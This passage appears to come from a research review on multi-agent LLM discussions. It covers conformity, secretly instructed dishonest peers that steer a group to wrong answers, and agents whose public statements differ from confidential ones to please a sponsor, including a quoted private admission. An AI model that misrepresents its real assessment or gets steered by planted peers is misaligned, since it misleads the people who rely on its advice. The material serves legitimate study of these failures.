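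*PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons with similar results. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models and found that discussion often matches or does worse than a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Kim and colleagues studied groups of tool-using agents and found that a group's advantage over a single model shrinks as that model gets better, and becomes a disadvantage once the model alone succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits the arithmetic of collapses and corrections, though these groups differ from the simple discussions described here.

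*MADIAVE* (2025) reports the clearest exception, on the task of inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state. Two GPT-4o agents discussed each product for five rounds, making ten calls to the model. They were right 87.9% of the time, against 86.7% for a vote among ten separate answers and 85.7% for a single answer. The advantage was larger for products whose attributes were harder to infer. However, the comparison matches the number of calls but not tokens, so the discussing agents still read more text. The gain over voting is also only 1.2 percentage points, on one kind of task.

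*MADIAVE* gives some reason to expect discussion to help when the evidence is easy to overlook. One agent may notice a detail that the other missed, and the other can then check it, whereas a vote would count only their answers. Discussion should help even more if the agents start with different information. Suppose three agents each read a different third of a contract, and the correct answer depends on combining a clause from each part. None of them can answer reliably alone, so a vote would not help, but they could reach the answer by telling one another what they have read. Qian recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools for this reason, but leaves a direct test to future work.

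## Why agents abandon their answers in discussion

Suppose an agent answers B to a multiple-choice question, reads that its four peers answered C, and then answers C itself. A peer's argument may have persuaded it, or it may have followed the group without weighing any argument. But it might have changed its answer even without seeing its peers' answers, if someone had asked it to think again. Language models also produce text partly at random, so it might have given a different answer to the same prompt.

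Comparing an agent's answers before and after a discussion doesn't show why it changed them, so researchers add controls. They ask the agent again without showing it any peer responses, which measures how often it changes its answer anyway, or repeat the identical first prompt to measure the randomness in its answers. They show it the peers' answers without their reasoning to test whether the answers alone are enough to change its own. They also vary how many peers give the same answer to test whether the number affects the agent.

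### One answer, asked again in three ways

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined these controls. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 first answers. Each copy then answered again in three separate calls, each starting from its own first answer. In one call it saw nothing from the other copies, in another it saw their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

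| What the agent did | Cases | Share of all 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers in view | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both of those calls, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Showed some other pattern | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the 960 cases *strict conformity* and report a rate of 29.3%, which is their share of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when asked alone. The 37% is a share of all cases, so the two percentages can't be added. Both cover only the questions on which the copies disagreed, about a fifth of the test, and the model was probably unsure about those to begin with.

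Conformity would have looked much more common without the call that left out the peers' answers. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases when they saw their peers' answers. But in 1,342 of these cases they also changed when asked alone, and in another 134 they switched to an answer that no peer had given.

Even the 960 may be too high, because each agent answered only once in each condition, and an agent that changed its answer at random could count as conforming if the new answer matched a peer's. In 581 cases, the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it when it saw the peers' answers. In 1,094 cases, it kept its answer when alone but changed it when it saw the peers' answers. These two numbers should be about equal if the peers' answers had no effect. The difference of 513, or about 10% of all cases, is a rough estimate of how many changes the peers caused. It may be too low,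 since peers who agree with an agent can make it less likely to change its answer.

To measure randomness directly, the researchers sent GPT-4o the same prompt three times for each of 198 science questions from another test, GPQA-Diamond. They set the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero, but two answers to the same question still differed 22.4% of the time. The model also changed a fixed earlier answer more often when asked to reconsider (16.7% of the time) than when asked to answer again (8.8%).

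Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers, with or without seeing their peers' answers. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when asked again alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw the peers' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it more stable. Among answers that the models kept when asked again alone, the published counts imply strict conformity rates of about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% for Qwen3-Plus.

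### Right to wrong, and wrong to right

Of GPT-4o's 960 conforming changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Conformity therefore corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. The 487 changes that required the peers' reasoning were no better, with 146 going from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

An agent can adopt a correct answer only if a peer has given one. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that were right with agents that were wrong but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of the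 right ones switched to a wrong answer. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents were somewhat more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one, but this didn't improve the group's decision. A vote after the full exchange was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions, the same as a vote after the agents had reconsidered alone.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, got a worse result with groups of three agents. They combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in ten ways, had each group discuss 100 questions from each of three tests for two rounds, and repeated the experiment five times. Discussion lowered accuracy compared with a vote on the first answers in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after discussion for the groups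 with two copies of a stronger model and one weaker model.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

The changes in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the Llama group lost about 7 to 8 points on every test. Among agents that changed their answers, Wynn and colleagues report more moves from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though they chart only the proportions and don't give counts. Agents that kept a right answer in the first round were also less likely to keep it in the second.

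This doesn't necessarily mean that wrong answers were more persuasive, since most of these groups started with more right answers than wrong ones and so had more right answers to lose. In Hao and colleagues' study, by contrast, only 37% of the agents' first answers on the disputed questions were right. Wynn and colleagues also had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone. They asked agents for an "updated answer" that used the other agents' reasoning as advice, and some agents may have changed their answers because they took this as a request to do so.

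One attempt to counter sycophancy was to tell agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them. That would make sense if the agents were treating their peers' answers as evidence, because an incentive to be correct would then give them more reason to follow their peers.

### Outnumbered agents

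Wynn and colleagues found that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. The same pattern appears in Hao and colleagues' data for GPT-4o agents that had kept a correct answer when asked alone.

| Peers who shared the right answer | Agents | Moved to a peer's wrong answer on seeing answers | The same, on seeing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
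| 1 of 4 | 238 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 2 of 4 | 362 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 768 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

The table overstates the effect of numbers if isolated agents tend to face harder questions and hold their answers less firmly. Hao and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, varying only the answers of its four peers. The agent ended up right on 5.6% of the questions when no peer was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. The largest increase came when the peers became evenly split between the right answer and the wrong one.

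*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dishonest peers can lead an agent to a wrong answer. One agent consulted five peers and then gave the final answer. The researchers varied how many of the peers, from none to all five, were secretly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Most of these models resisted one or two dishonest peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five were dishonest. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

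Following a majority can still be the best choice for an agent with no reason to distrust its peers. Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If six of them disagree with the seventh, the odds that the six are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. The seventh agent should switch unless it can check the answer itself. This calculation fails if the six share a misconception or if someone has told them to lie. The deciding agent in Ko and colleagues' experiment couldn't know about the secret instructions, so the experiment is better evidence that a dishonest majority can control a decision than that the deciding agent reasons badly.

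Whether agents abandon their answers depends on more than how many peers disagree. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) again finds that agents conform to majorities, but the effect also depends on who the peers are. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) finds that agents don't simply follow the majority, and that their responses vary with the model and the direction of persuasion.

### Peers with a track record

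An agent may also have learned from earlier discussions whether its peers are reliable. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, included such histories in BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 reasoning questions. They tested 11 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families under five protocols. The tested model answered last, after six peers whose answers the researchers had written in advance.

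| Protocol | Peers in earlier discussions | Peers on the current question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | None |
| Correct Guidance | None | Right |
| Wrong Guidance | None | Wrong |
| Trust | Right | Wrong |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right |

Nobody told the model which earlier answers were correct. The next table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly under each of three protocols.

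| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |

Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the name doesn't fit Doubt, where the peers give the right answer and a model that gets the question wrong is departing from the group. Weng and colleagues think the model has learned to distrust its peers. It may instead be continuing a pattern, because the transcript in their published example shows it disagreeing with the peers in the earlier discussion. They didn't ask the models again without peers, so these rates also include answers that would have changed anyway.

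Under Wrong Guidance, the 7B Qwen2 model gave up 95.3% of its right answers, compared with 28.9% for the larger 72B model.

A longer history had a modest effect. Under Trust, Llama3-70B's error rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier discussion to 44.4% after five. The number of peers acting together mattered more. Under Doubt, the same model's error rate was 32.6% when three of the six peers acted together and 69.9% when all six did. But breaking up a unanimous group doesn't always reduce errors. Under Trust, Qwen2-72B's error rate rose from about 30% when all six peers acted together to 39.9% when one did not.

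Weng and colleagues tested two remedies by measuring the *independence rate*, the share of a model's initially correct answers that stay correct under both Trust and Doubt. One remedy replaced the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant with a persona that thinks independently. It raised Llama3-70B's rate from 28.6% to 40.0% and Qwen2-72B's from 57.6% to 68.6%.

The other remedy, *reflection*, asked the model to double-check its answer. It raised Llama3-70B's rate to 68.5% but hardly changed Qwen2-72B's. Under Trust, it raised Qwen2-72B's error rate from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model often dropped its own answer and joined the majority when it double-checked.

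Encouraging agents to be independent can also stop them from correcting their mistakes. Hao and colleagues gave a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points and switches from wrong to right by 2.1, with no measurable gain in accuracy. In another test, they used the answer key to select only agents that were right and had kept their answer when asked alone. The same kind of prompt then raised accuracy by 14.6 points among those most at risk of conforming. In practice nobody has the answer key, so a general instruction to stand firm also leads some agents to keep wrong answers.

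Asking models why they changed their answers doesn't settle the cause. In cases where Weng and colleagues thought a model had conformed, Llama3-70B acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of 254, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. This difference may reflect how each model tends to explain itself more than how it reached its answer.

### Good arguments, long arguments and capable opponents

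A false argument can convince a model even when it comes from a single peer. Hao and colleagues presented the right answer to models as their own earlier answer, then showed them a peer's wrong answer with different kinds of supporting text. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
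|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when given the plausible argument. Compared with a bare claim, general text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt it and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. These rates don't apply to ordinary discussions, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The plausible arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the general text, so length may explain part of the difference between their effects.

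Ko and colleagues tested the effect of length separately by having a single dishonest peer argue in anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. The deciding agent became less accurate as the arguments got longer. They compare this to the *dominant speaker effect*, in which people mistake talkativeness for competence. But longer arguments can also contain more points, so the agent may have responded to those rather than to length.

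Another experiment tested *perceived expertise* by replacing three dishonest peers with more capable models. The deciding agent did worse, although nobody told it which models it was consulting. It could judge their expertise only from what they wrote, and more capable models may simply write better arguments. In several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, perhaps because Qwen models write similarly. In another test, dishonest peers stressed their credentials, argued in a logical format or appealed to emotion. Stressing credentials or logic could mislead the agent more, but the effect depended on the agent and the task.

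In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 debates on five contested topics, including basic income and the death penalty. The debaters were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4o played a neutral participant that supported the most persuasive debater after each of three turns.

When two debaters argued against one of equal ability, the neutral agent supported the larger side in 58 to 72% of turns. Siding with one of the three debaters at random would favour the larger side 67% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the neutral agent gave the majority any extra weight, although Choi, Kim and colleagues interpret it as conformity to the majority.

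The evidence about ability is stronger. With one debater on each side, the more capable model won 60 to 74% of turns. Alone against two weaker models, it still won 58 to 66%, compared with the third expected by chance. The topics have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the stronger models had better reasons or just sounded more convincing.

### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

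When every agent reacts to all the others, a small shared bias can grow. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent chooses one of two options, counted as +1 and −1, and *m* is the group's average. If *m* is 0, the group is evenly split, and if it is 1, everyone has chosen the first option. For identical agents, the expected average in the next round is

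m(next) = tanh[(λz × m + b) / T]

Here λ is conformity, the weight an agent gives to each peer's choice; z is the number of peers it can see; and b is its own bias towards one option. T is the randomness of its choice, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

When x is near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so each round multiplies a small lean by about λz/T. If λz/T is above 1, the lean grows until nearly everyone agrees. If it is below 1, the lean soon levels off. Suppose b/T is 0.1, so each agent starts with a 55% chance of choosing the first option. If λz/T is 2, the expected share choosing it rises to 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over the next four rounds. If λz/T is 0.5, the share settles at about 60%. In groups of three to ten agents, chance variation makes the change around the threshold gradual.

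The urn model in *Debate or Vote* predicts no such growth, because its agents respond to a majority only in proportion to its size. Above Okawa's threshold, agents respond more than proportionally.

Okawa tested the prediction on 11 models, including DeepSeek V3 and versions of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3. The agents chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should do jobs such as arranging food or coordinating security. Neither task has a right answer, so a strong consensus reflects bias. Agents saw only each other's choices. Okawa could also make one option more likely by adjusting the model's output probabilities directly. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led nearly all agents to choose the same option. Higher temperatures or fewer visible peers weakened the consensus.

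Identical agents with little randomness will give the same answer without any discussion, so near-unanimity at a low temperature doesn't by itself show conformity. If λ is zero, the formula becomes tanh(b/T), which still approaches 1 as T falls. Growing agreement from one round to the next is better evidence of conformity, and Llama 3.1 405B showed this on the Jane and John task.

Okawa also estimated λ from how choices changed between rounds. DeepSeek V3 had the highest positive value, but the GPT-4.1 models had negative values, meaning they tended to move away from their peers' choices. The threshold can't apply to a negative λ, so the near-unanimity that GPT-4.1 Nano reached at low temperatures probably came more from shared bias than from conformity.

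The pattern also appeared in more realistic tasks. When ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios over seven rounds, they quickly converged on US shares at low temperatures and earned worse returns. Groups of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents that judged other models' answers came to favour answers from their own model. Mixing agents with different temperatures reduced the bias and improved performance on both tasks. On the letter task, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents reached a weaker consensus than groups that all used the same model.

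More randomness doesn't necessarily make agents less conformist. When Hao and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 on the science questions, it changed more answers when asked alone (47%, up from 39%), but its strict-conformity rate fell only from 29% to 27%. Okawa's model allows for this because T and λ are separate quantities.

### Opposed debaters who both expect to win

Language models can also give an opponent's case too little weight. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, two Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately stated its chance of winning.

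Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to about 100%. Instead, the average debater put its chance at 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the last one. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up putting their chances above 75%.

A debater may have good reason to be confident if its opponent is weaker, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

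The timing of the estimates may explain part of the rise. Each debater gave its estimate after writing its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so the opponent hadn't yet answered its latest points. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the reply it hadn't seen.

GPT-4o-mini took part in these debates and in Wynn and colleagues' discussions. In the discussions, the prompt told it to treat other agents' reasoning as advice, while in the debates it had to defend an assigned side and rebut its opponent. The experiments measured different things, since a debater can expect to win without believing the motion, but they suggest that a model's readiness to give way depends partly on the role it is assigned. They also suggest that a debater's stated confidence is a poor guide for a judge.

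## When agents say one thing publicly and another privately

The conformity experiments mostly counted answers that an agent's peers could read. An agent that adopts its peers' answer in a discussion may repeat it when a researcher asks separately, or it may return to its own. If agents conform only in public, asking each of them separately would recover the answers that the discussion suppressed. If their private answers have changed too, asking separately won't help. If only their private answers have changed, the transcript will show more disagreement than remains among the agents.

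### Asking the same agent twice

In the two-channel method, the experimenter sends the same model two requests at the same point in a discussion, both containing the agent's instructions and the discussion so far. One asks for a message that the other participants will read, and the other for a response that they will never see. Only the public message joins the shared history, so the private response can't affect what happens next, and the experimenter can repeat the procedure at every turn.

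An agent's public and private responses can also differ because of wording or chance, so the experimenter needs control discussions in which the agent has no particular reason to answer differently in private.

Comparing both responses with the position that other participants are pushing gives four combinations.

| | Agrees in public | Does not agree in public |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in private | Acceptance | Hidden acceptance |
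| Does not agree in private | Compliance | Independence |

Readers can't tell acceptance from compliance, or hidden acceptance from independence, from a transcript alone. An agent that doesn't mention the disputed position counts as not publicly agreeing with it.

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, had earlier collected agents' private answers before and after a discussion, but not during it. They gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo different national personas and had them debate survey questions about international relations in groups of five. In groups that began with four agents against one, 47% of the lone dissenters privately returned to their original opinion afterwards. During the debate, the dissenters who later returned to it had expressed a different opinion 43% of the time on average, which looks like compliance.

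However, some of this may be noise. After the debates, 15.6% of all private opinions matched neither the agent's original opinion nor anything anyone had said. Baltaji and colleagues also found that the agent chosen to speak first sometimes changed its opinion after learning only the other agents' nationalities.

### Workplace debates in which agreement pays

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, collected both public and private answers at every turn. Two copies of one model played colleagues who had to decide whether to promote a candidate, endorse a climate bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree. In the promotion scenario, for example, one agent was a senior committee member who sponsored the candidate, while the other's role gave it more reason to be cautious. None of the decisions had a correct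 answer.

Each debate lasted five rounds. At each turn, the agent wrote an "off the record" statement, described in the instructions as confidential, and then a public one. Both statements had to begin with one of the two decisions, so the agent couldn't avoid taking a side. The agents had no instructions to agree, persuade each other or reach a consensus, and didn't know how many turns remained.

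The researchers then varied the relationship between the two colleagues. In some debates, they added a fact about the past or future that meant one agent, the target, would gain by visibly agreeing with its counterpart or lose by disagreeing. The target might owe the counterpart for earlier support, or depend on its goodwill later. In others, the added fact gave the target a reason to stick to the position that suited its own role. A baseline version added nothing. With ten models, three scenarios, five versions and five repetitions, there were 750 runs.

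The target's public and private decisions differed in 39.9% of turns when agreement was advantageous, compared with 2.8% at baseline and 0.5% when the added fact favoured the target's own role. So neither the off-the-record label nor extra information about the relationship was enough to make the two decisions differ often unless the target also had a reason to agree in public. The counterpart, which had no such reason, gave different decisions in only 0.6% of turns.

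Even with the decisions removed from the text, an automatic classifier judged the target's public and private statements contradictory in 19.4% of turns, up from 2.1% at baseline. In one promotion debate, the target wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". It added that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

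The 39.9% doesn't show whether the target changed its public or its private answer, but Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report how often each matched the counterpart's public decision. Averaged over all models, public agreement rose from about 2% at baseline to 49% when agreement was advantageous, and private agreement rose from about 3% to 18%. The target therefore changed mainly its public answers, but its private answers shifted somewhat too. The next table gives each model's averages over the versions in which agreement was advantageous.

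| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed in private | Public and private differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 21% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 30% | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 20% | 63% |
| GLM-5 | 83% | 17% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 75% | 9% | 78% |
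| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 7% | 91% |

The models' rates of agreement varied much more in public than in private. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always agreed with its counterpart in public, yet it had the lowest rate of private agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest difference between its public and private decisions, partly because it agreed less often in public and partly because, when it did, it usually agreed in private too. A small difference therefore doesn't prove that a model resists pressure. Similarly, facts about the future produced a smaller difference between public and private decisions than facts about the past (34% against 46%), but more agreement both in public (53% against 44%) and in private (23% against 13%).

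The published standard error for the 39.9% is 1.3 points, which is probably too small. It would be right for 1,500 independent turns, but these turns came from 300 debates of five turns each. The difference from the baseline is still too large for this to change the conclusion.

A separate survey showed a weaker effect. At each turn, the target answered 15 questions both publicly and privately, about topics such as its confidence and the professional risk of disagreeing. Its public and private answers fell on opposite sides of neutral 6.6% of the time when agreement was advantageous, compared with 2.6% at baseline. In private it tended to rate the proposal slightly lower and acknowledge slightly more pressure, but these shifts came mostly from a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro.

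An agent can also give the same decision publicly and privately but be less candid in public. Claude Opus 4.6, playing the counterpart, endorsed the climate bill both times, but admitted privately that its proposed compromise was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the agent's role as an advocate, since nobody had given it a reason to please the other agent.

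They call the target agent's behaviour *latent objective emergence*, meaning that its answers come to serve a social aim that nobody gave it. They caution that the term describes a pattern in the agent's output, and that off-the-record answers don't reveal its beliefs any more directly than public ones do. The agent may be writing what an employee in its position would plausibly say in a meeting and then in confidence. But even if the agent is only playing a part, a real committee that it advises will still receive the recommendation that suits the sponsor.

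### Ten agents and a repeated falsehood

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the agents' private answers changed more than their public ones. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were told to argue for the same false answer whenever the topic came up. The others didn't know this and weren't told to check facts. After each round, each of these others answered the question privately, in a separate call. Another model judged whether that answer was true or false, and whether the agent's chat messages endorsed the falsehood.

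The experiment used six models and 143 questions from three collections. Huang and colleagues picked questions to which a screening model almost never gave the chosen false answer, so if agents gave that answer later, the discussion was probably the cause. Without an insistent agent, 0.6% of ordinary agents privately gave the false answer at the end. One insistent agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

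Having more ordinary agents in the discussion helped little on average. On a smaller set of questions, an ordinary agent alone with one insistent agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten. This difference wasn't statistically significant, even though the insistent agent wrote half the messages in the pair and only a tenth in the group. The direction of the effect depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer much less often in a group (46%) than in a pair (83%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so more often in a group (71%) than in a pair (47%).

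The ordinary agents seem to have persuaded one another. With three insistent agents present, an ordinary agent that hadn't yet adopted the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if no other ordinary agent had, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a question that misleads five agents is probably more likely to mislead a sixth.

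The private and public figures come from *exposed turns*, in which the ordinary agent speaks after at least one insistent agent. With three insistent agents, the private answer was false in 51.6% of exposed turns, but the agent publicly endorsed the falsehood in only 19.7%. When the private answer was false, the agent publicly endorsed it 34% of the time, ignored the subject 37%, hedged 21% and rejected it 7%. Most of the gap therefore comes from agents staying silent or hedging rather than contradicting their private answers.

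In one discussion about where Jan van de Cappelle was born, three agents insisted on Orchies, although the right answer is Amsterdam. Grace, an ordinary agent, privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round. In the chat between those answers, it only asked why so many others had come across Amsterdam.

The private question came after the whole round, so an agent could have changed its answer after speaking, but this explains little of the gap because 88% of the false answers given after a round had already been false before it. The form of the exchange explains more, because agents are asked for an answer in private but can talk about something else in an open chat. Agents whose private answer was true rejected the falsehood in only 62% of their turns. If agents with a false private answer had voiced it equally often, public endorsements would have appeared in roughly 34%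 of exposed turns, and more than half of the gap between 51.6% and 19.7% would remain. Huang and colleagues add that the judging model may have missed implicit endorsements, so 19.7% could be too low.

Agreeing in public often came before a change in the private answer. To be sure of the order, the researchers looked at agents that gave the true answer in private and then spoke first in the next round. After that round, 27.8% of those that had publicly endorsed the falsehood also gave it in private, compared with 1.8% of those that had publicly rejected it. The agents that endorsed it may have been less certain to begin with, so this doesn't prove that going along publicly causes private acceptance.

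Knowing the answer beforehand didn't reliably keep a model from ending with a false one. On one collection of facts, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three agents insisting on a false answer, HY3 ended with that answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

### Why the two experiments point in opposite directions

The published rates are detailed enough to sort the turns in both experiments into the four combinations. The figures for the factual discussions are approximate because they are calculated from averages across models and question collections.

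| | Workplace debates, agreement advantageous | Factual discussions, three insistent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 47% | 46% |
| Compliance | 35% | 2% |
| Acceptance | 13% | 18% |
| Hidden acceptance | 4% | 34% |

Agents resisted both publicly and privately in just under half of the turns in each experiment. In the remaining turns, compliance was most common in the workplace debates, and hidden acceptance was most common in the factual discussions.

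One likely reason is the kind of pressure. An agent indebted to a sponsor has a reason to agree where the sponsor can see it, but the debt is not evidence about whether the candidate deserves promotion. Much of the reason to agree therefore disappears when the agent answers in confidence. In the factual discussions, the insistent agents had no power over the others. They repeated a claim, and the agent who heard it still had it in memory when questioned privately. This resembles Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative and informational influence.

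The subject matter differed too. In the workplace debates, the agent's role supplied a position, and the private request repeated the description of that role, so the agent could work out the same position at every turn. A role such as "teacher" or "historian" doesn't help with a question about an obscure birthplace. The agent has to rely on what the model retained from training, which may be uncertain, and several confident statements from others are some evidence about a fact. For one collection, Huang and colleagues kept only questions that the screening model answered correctly between 50% and 90% of the time, so there was often room for doubt.

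The private requests also had different wording. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues told the agent that its response was confidential. The request that Huang and colleagues print doesn't mention confidentiality, and it asks the agent to use both its knowledge and "what was discussed". An agent could take this as a request to report the group's view.

Huang and colleagues tested this by returning to saved discussions and asking some of the questions again with different wording. With the original wording, 58.8% of the final answers in this sample were false. That fell to 53.1% when they asked for the answer the agent itself believed and said it was free to disagree with the discussion. Hiding which earlier messages the agent had written made little further difference, so the agents weren't just staying consistent with their own words. In 13.7% of cases, agents named the falsehood when asked what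 the group had concluded but gave the true answer as their own.

Wording therefore explains only a small part of the result on average, though its effect varied by model. The alternative wordings lowered Gemma 4's rate from 69.8% to 54.8% but hardly changed Mistral Small 3.2's. None of them promised confidentiality, so they don't show what would happen with the off-the-record request from the workplace debates.

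The two settings also differed in whether agents had to answer publicly. An agent in the workplace debates had to choose a decision publicly at every turn, so it could hide its acceptance only by contradicting its private decision. In the chat, it could do so by staying silent. Requiring a public answer in every round of the factual discussions would probably move many turns from hidden acceptance to acceptance, and perhaps some to compliance.

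Differences between models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B took part in both experiments and behaved differently in each. In the workplace debates, it was among the models whose public and private decisions differed least, and it privately sided with its counterpart in only 21% of turns. In the factual discussions, it ended with the highest rate of false private answers.

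Neither experiment varied these factors separately. Researchers could do so by having a senior colleague assert a false fact, with and without career consequences for disagreement, and requiring a public answer each time. They could then ask the private question in both wordings. If obligation causes compliance, the career consequences should change the public answer more than the private one.

### Reading an unstated premise inside the model

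A private answer always depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, instead looked for evidence in the model's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. They first tried to read the agent's preferred multiple-choice letter directly from the activations. But in 1,000 test cases where a coordinator had ordered the agent to report a particular letter, this method never ranked the agent's own letter first, so they then looked for a premise leading to the answer.

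For example, the agent must name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer "Madrid", it must first work out that the country is Spain, which nobody mentions. The agent answers correctly alone, then three scripted peers all say "Rome". The researchers check whether the agent's activations still represent Spain as it begins its second answer.

To do this, they used the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how an intermediate layer usually affects the model's output and uses that estimate to translate the layer's activations into a ranking of the words and word fragments the model can produce. The score is how often the original premise ranks in the top 100, minus how often an unrelated premise does, averaged over a set of layers. The vocabularies have at least 128,000 entries, so a premise is unlikely to reach the top 100 by chance. A score of 0 means the original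 premise appears there as often as the unrelated one, and a score of 1 means it always appears and the unrelated one never does.

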